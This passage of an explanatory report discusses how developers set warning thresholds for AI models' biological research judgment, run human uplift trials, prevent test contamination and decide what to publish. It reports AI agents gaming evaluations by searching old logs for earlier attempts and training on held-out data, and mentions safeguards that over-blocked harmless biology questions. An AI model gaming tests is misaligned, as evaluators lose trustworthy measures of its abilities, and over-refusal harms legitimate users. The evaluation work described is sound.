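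Early warning also requires a margin for the time it takes to prepare. Suppose a score of D would be dangerous, scores double every d months, and a developer needs L months to build safeguards. The alarm should sound at

warning score = D / 2^(L/d)

Suppose a compute multiplier of 8 on a biology version of TasteVal would be dangerous, and a developer needs six months' warning. The developer could set its warning threshold at 5.9 if scores doubled every 14 months, but would have to set it at 2 if they doubled every three months, as TasteVal scores have since December 2025. A threshold that looked cautious a year ago could now give almost no warning.

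A developer can also act on a forecast before any model has the capability. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level of its policy, and was increasing its safety testing in response. Forecasts give developers more time than test scores do, but they are easier to dispute. Developers should use them to start preparing early.

### People with models, or models alone?

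Tests of models alone are cheap enough to repeat for every release, but CB-2 is about what a team can do with a model. The team may catch the model's mistakes or add its own. Novices with models did worse than the models alone on some computer tasks, while experts caught errors that Mythos 5.1 missed.

The most relevant trial would compare scientists who have a current model but no specialist with specialists using only 2023 tools. The defensive biology exercise could not make this comparison because all five teams used Mythos 5.1. It was also far too small, since a trial needs nearly 100 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40 and 60 percent.

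Showing that generalists match specialists would take even more teams, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Ho and Berg add that laboratory trials can exaggerate a model's help if the task is too simple or participants receive equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. Trials can also understate that help if participants have less time and motivation than an attacker.

Ho and Berg suggest running such trials regularly, perhaps every six months, rather than for every model. If judgment improved at its recent rate on TasteVal, it could quadruple between trials. Developers would therefore need frequent tests of models alone to decide when to bring the next human trial forward.

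### When a test becomes training material

Once a test is public, developers can train models on it or on similar examples, such as the pairs of ideas in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*.

A model that scores higher after such training may have learned to judge research better, which would make it more dangerous as well as more useful. Or it may have learned habits that only help on the test, such as preferring newer ideas. Evaluators can tell these apart by keeping a second test in a different format and using it rarely. If both scores rise, the model's judgment has probably improved.

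Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret, and Baig and colleagues share theirs with AI safety researchers on request. Kanke published all 415 experiments with their results, which helps other researchers but allows later models to train on them. Zhong and colleagues plan to keep moving their cutoff forward, so each year's papers provide new answers.

A model can cheat during a test even if the test is kept secret. ARIA found that its agents sometimes looked through old logs for previous attempts instead of running their own experiments, and had to block their access. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every submission and threw out the ones that broke the rules, most often by training on data reserved for checking progress.

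For dangerous abilities, evaluators should also train a copy of the model on the skill being tested, and score it before and after. Both scores are useful here, although such training would spoil an ordinary ranking of models. The first score shows what the developer's model can do now, and the second is closer to what someone who stole the model might get it to do.

### How much should developers publish?

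Publishing results about dangerous ideas can itself be dangerous. When two pandemic experts looked for new threats with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI kept their work in a secure setting and published only a general verdict. According to the system card, which Turner quotes, even describing specific findings could draw attention to harmful insights. The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most tests, because a promising idea may be the one thing an attacker lacks. A score on a knowledge test would give an attacker almost nothing.

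Ho and Berg accept that developers have to withhold some details, but point out that they often leave out harmless ones too. An attacker would gain little from knowing the range of possible scores, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or who the testers were. Without these details, readers have to trust a company that has an incentive to find its own model safe, because a worrying result could delay a release or require costly safeguards.

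Outside assessors can reduce this conflict if they see the secret material and publish their own conclusions. They would be most useful before testing starts, when they could record the threshold, the number of cases and the human comparison. Developers could publish that record immediately while keeping the tasks and ideas private. Readers would then at least know later whether the developers had changed their standards.

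This arrangement still means showing dangerous ideas to more people. It is easier to justify when a few assessors examine the material on the developer's premises than when several organizations want their own copies. The conflict mostly disappears for tests built on harmless proxies, such as predicting the results of battery experiments. Those answers need to stay secret only to keep them out of training data, and the developer can publish them once it retires the test.

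### Warning levels below CB-2

Anthropic already adds safeguards before it decides that a model has crossed CB-2, but it chooses when to do so. A June 2026 proposal would turn this into a commitment. It would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on measurements such as how quickly people finish a task with the model or how often they have to correct it. The developer would announce beforehand what it would do at each level.

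The proposal's main argument is that the present system leans toward concluding that a model has not crossed CB-2. A developer needs evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed it, but one missing ability is enough to conclude that it has not. Suppose the process needs ten abilities, and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of overlooking an ability the model has. A model with all ten would appear to lack at least one about 40 percent of the time.

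With intermediate levels, progress on a single bottleneck would be enough to require action, and a developer that did not respond would have to explain why. For research judgment, a model might reach a lower level by predicting unpublished biology results better than generalist scientists do, and a higher level by helping generalists match specialists in a blind trial.

The proposal does not specify where to set the levels, which is the difficult part. Progress on one step may also add little danger if another step still blocks the project. For example, a model that halves the time a team spends reading papers could trigger a warning even if the team still cannot choose a workable idea. Levels tied to judgment would avoid some of these false alarms, but they would miss the danger from teams that already have a specialist.

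False alarms are also a problem, as when Fable 5's safeguards at first blocked harmless biology questions. Developers would still write their own levels, so they could revise an inconvenient one, as Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2. A sudden improvement could also take a new model past several levels at once, leaving no time between them.

These objections are strongest against levels that automatically restrict access. A first level could instead trigger a larger test, a review by outside specialists and work on safeguards, none of which would block harmless questions. In the event of a false alarm, the developer would lose some money and a few weeks. Restrictions could wait for a higher level and better evidence, provided the first level was reached early enough to leave time to collect that evidence.
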